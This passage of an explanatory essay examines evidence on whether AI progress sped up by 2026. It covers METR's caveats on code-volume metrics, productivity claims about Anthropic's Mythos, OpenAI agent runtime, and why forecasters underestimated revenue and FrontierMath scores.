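
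The amount of code written is even harder to interpret. In a July note, METR (2026) listed reasons why it exaggerates AI's help. AI may use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. It also makes it very easy to write minor programs that nobody would have bothered with before, and these may be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as ordinary code. Suppose a company produces eight times as much code as before. If the code is twice as long as necessary, the company has four times as many working functions. If three quarters of those are each worth a tenth as much as the others, the value of its output has risen only 1.3-fold.

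Research also depends on computing power, so progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research, according to a guess in the July note. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, while the company's documentation for the model put the overall speed-up "well short of" twofold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold figure is very unlikely if it means that AI helps as much as having everyone do all their work, including meetings, four times as fast.

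At OpenAI, coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August. Li and colleagues point out that this measures how long the agents ran, not how much research they got done. OpenAI had also increased its computing power, and people still had to steer the work. These figures are consistent with growing automation, which runaway growth would require, but they don't show whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

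### Why almost everyone expected too little

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If AI followed its earlier trends, the people who expected too little should have extended them, but if the trends broke, that wouldn't have been enough.

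Simply extending the earlier trend would also have underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. In an earlier post, Todd reported that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Working backwards from July at those rates gives roughly $7 billion at the end of 2024. Two more years of growth at 2024's rate would have brought that to about $70 billion, which is further off than the superforecasters' estimate.

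The total grew faster each year, which can happen even when neither company is accelerating. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.4-fold and 8-fold, and eventually settles near tenfold. Someone who saw only the total could mistake two steady exponentials for runaway growth. Forecasters could have avoided this error by extending each company's trend separately, if they had expected Anthropic's pace to last.

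Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September. Scores rise steeply in the middle of a benchmark's range, so a forecaster could miss by 62 points without any jump, just by expecting progress to be too slow. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, if α for this benchmark were 5, going from 32 to 94 percent would take 0.7 units of capability, or about a year of progress at the rate since April 2024.

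Cotra's forecast was too low even though she extended the long-run trend and then raised her guess above it in case progress had sped up. Together, the misses are consistent with trends becoming steeper and forecasters being reluctant to believe even the old ones. They offer little support for one large leap, because forecasts should then have been accurate until a particular month and wrong afterwards. They are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because a single speed-up in 2025 could have made the forecasts for revenue, mathematics and coding all too low.
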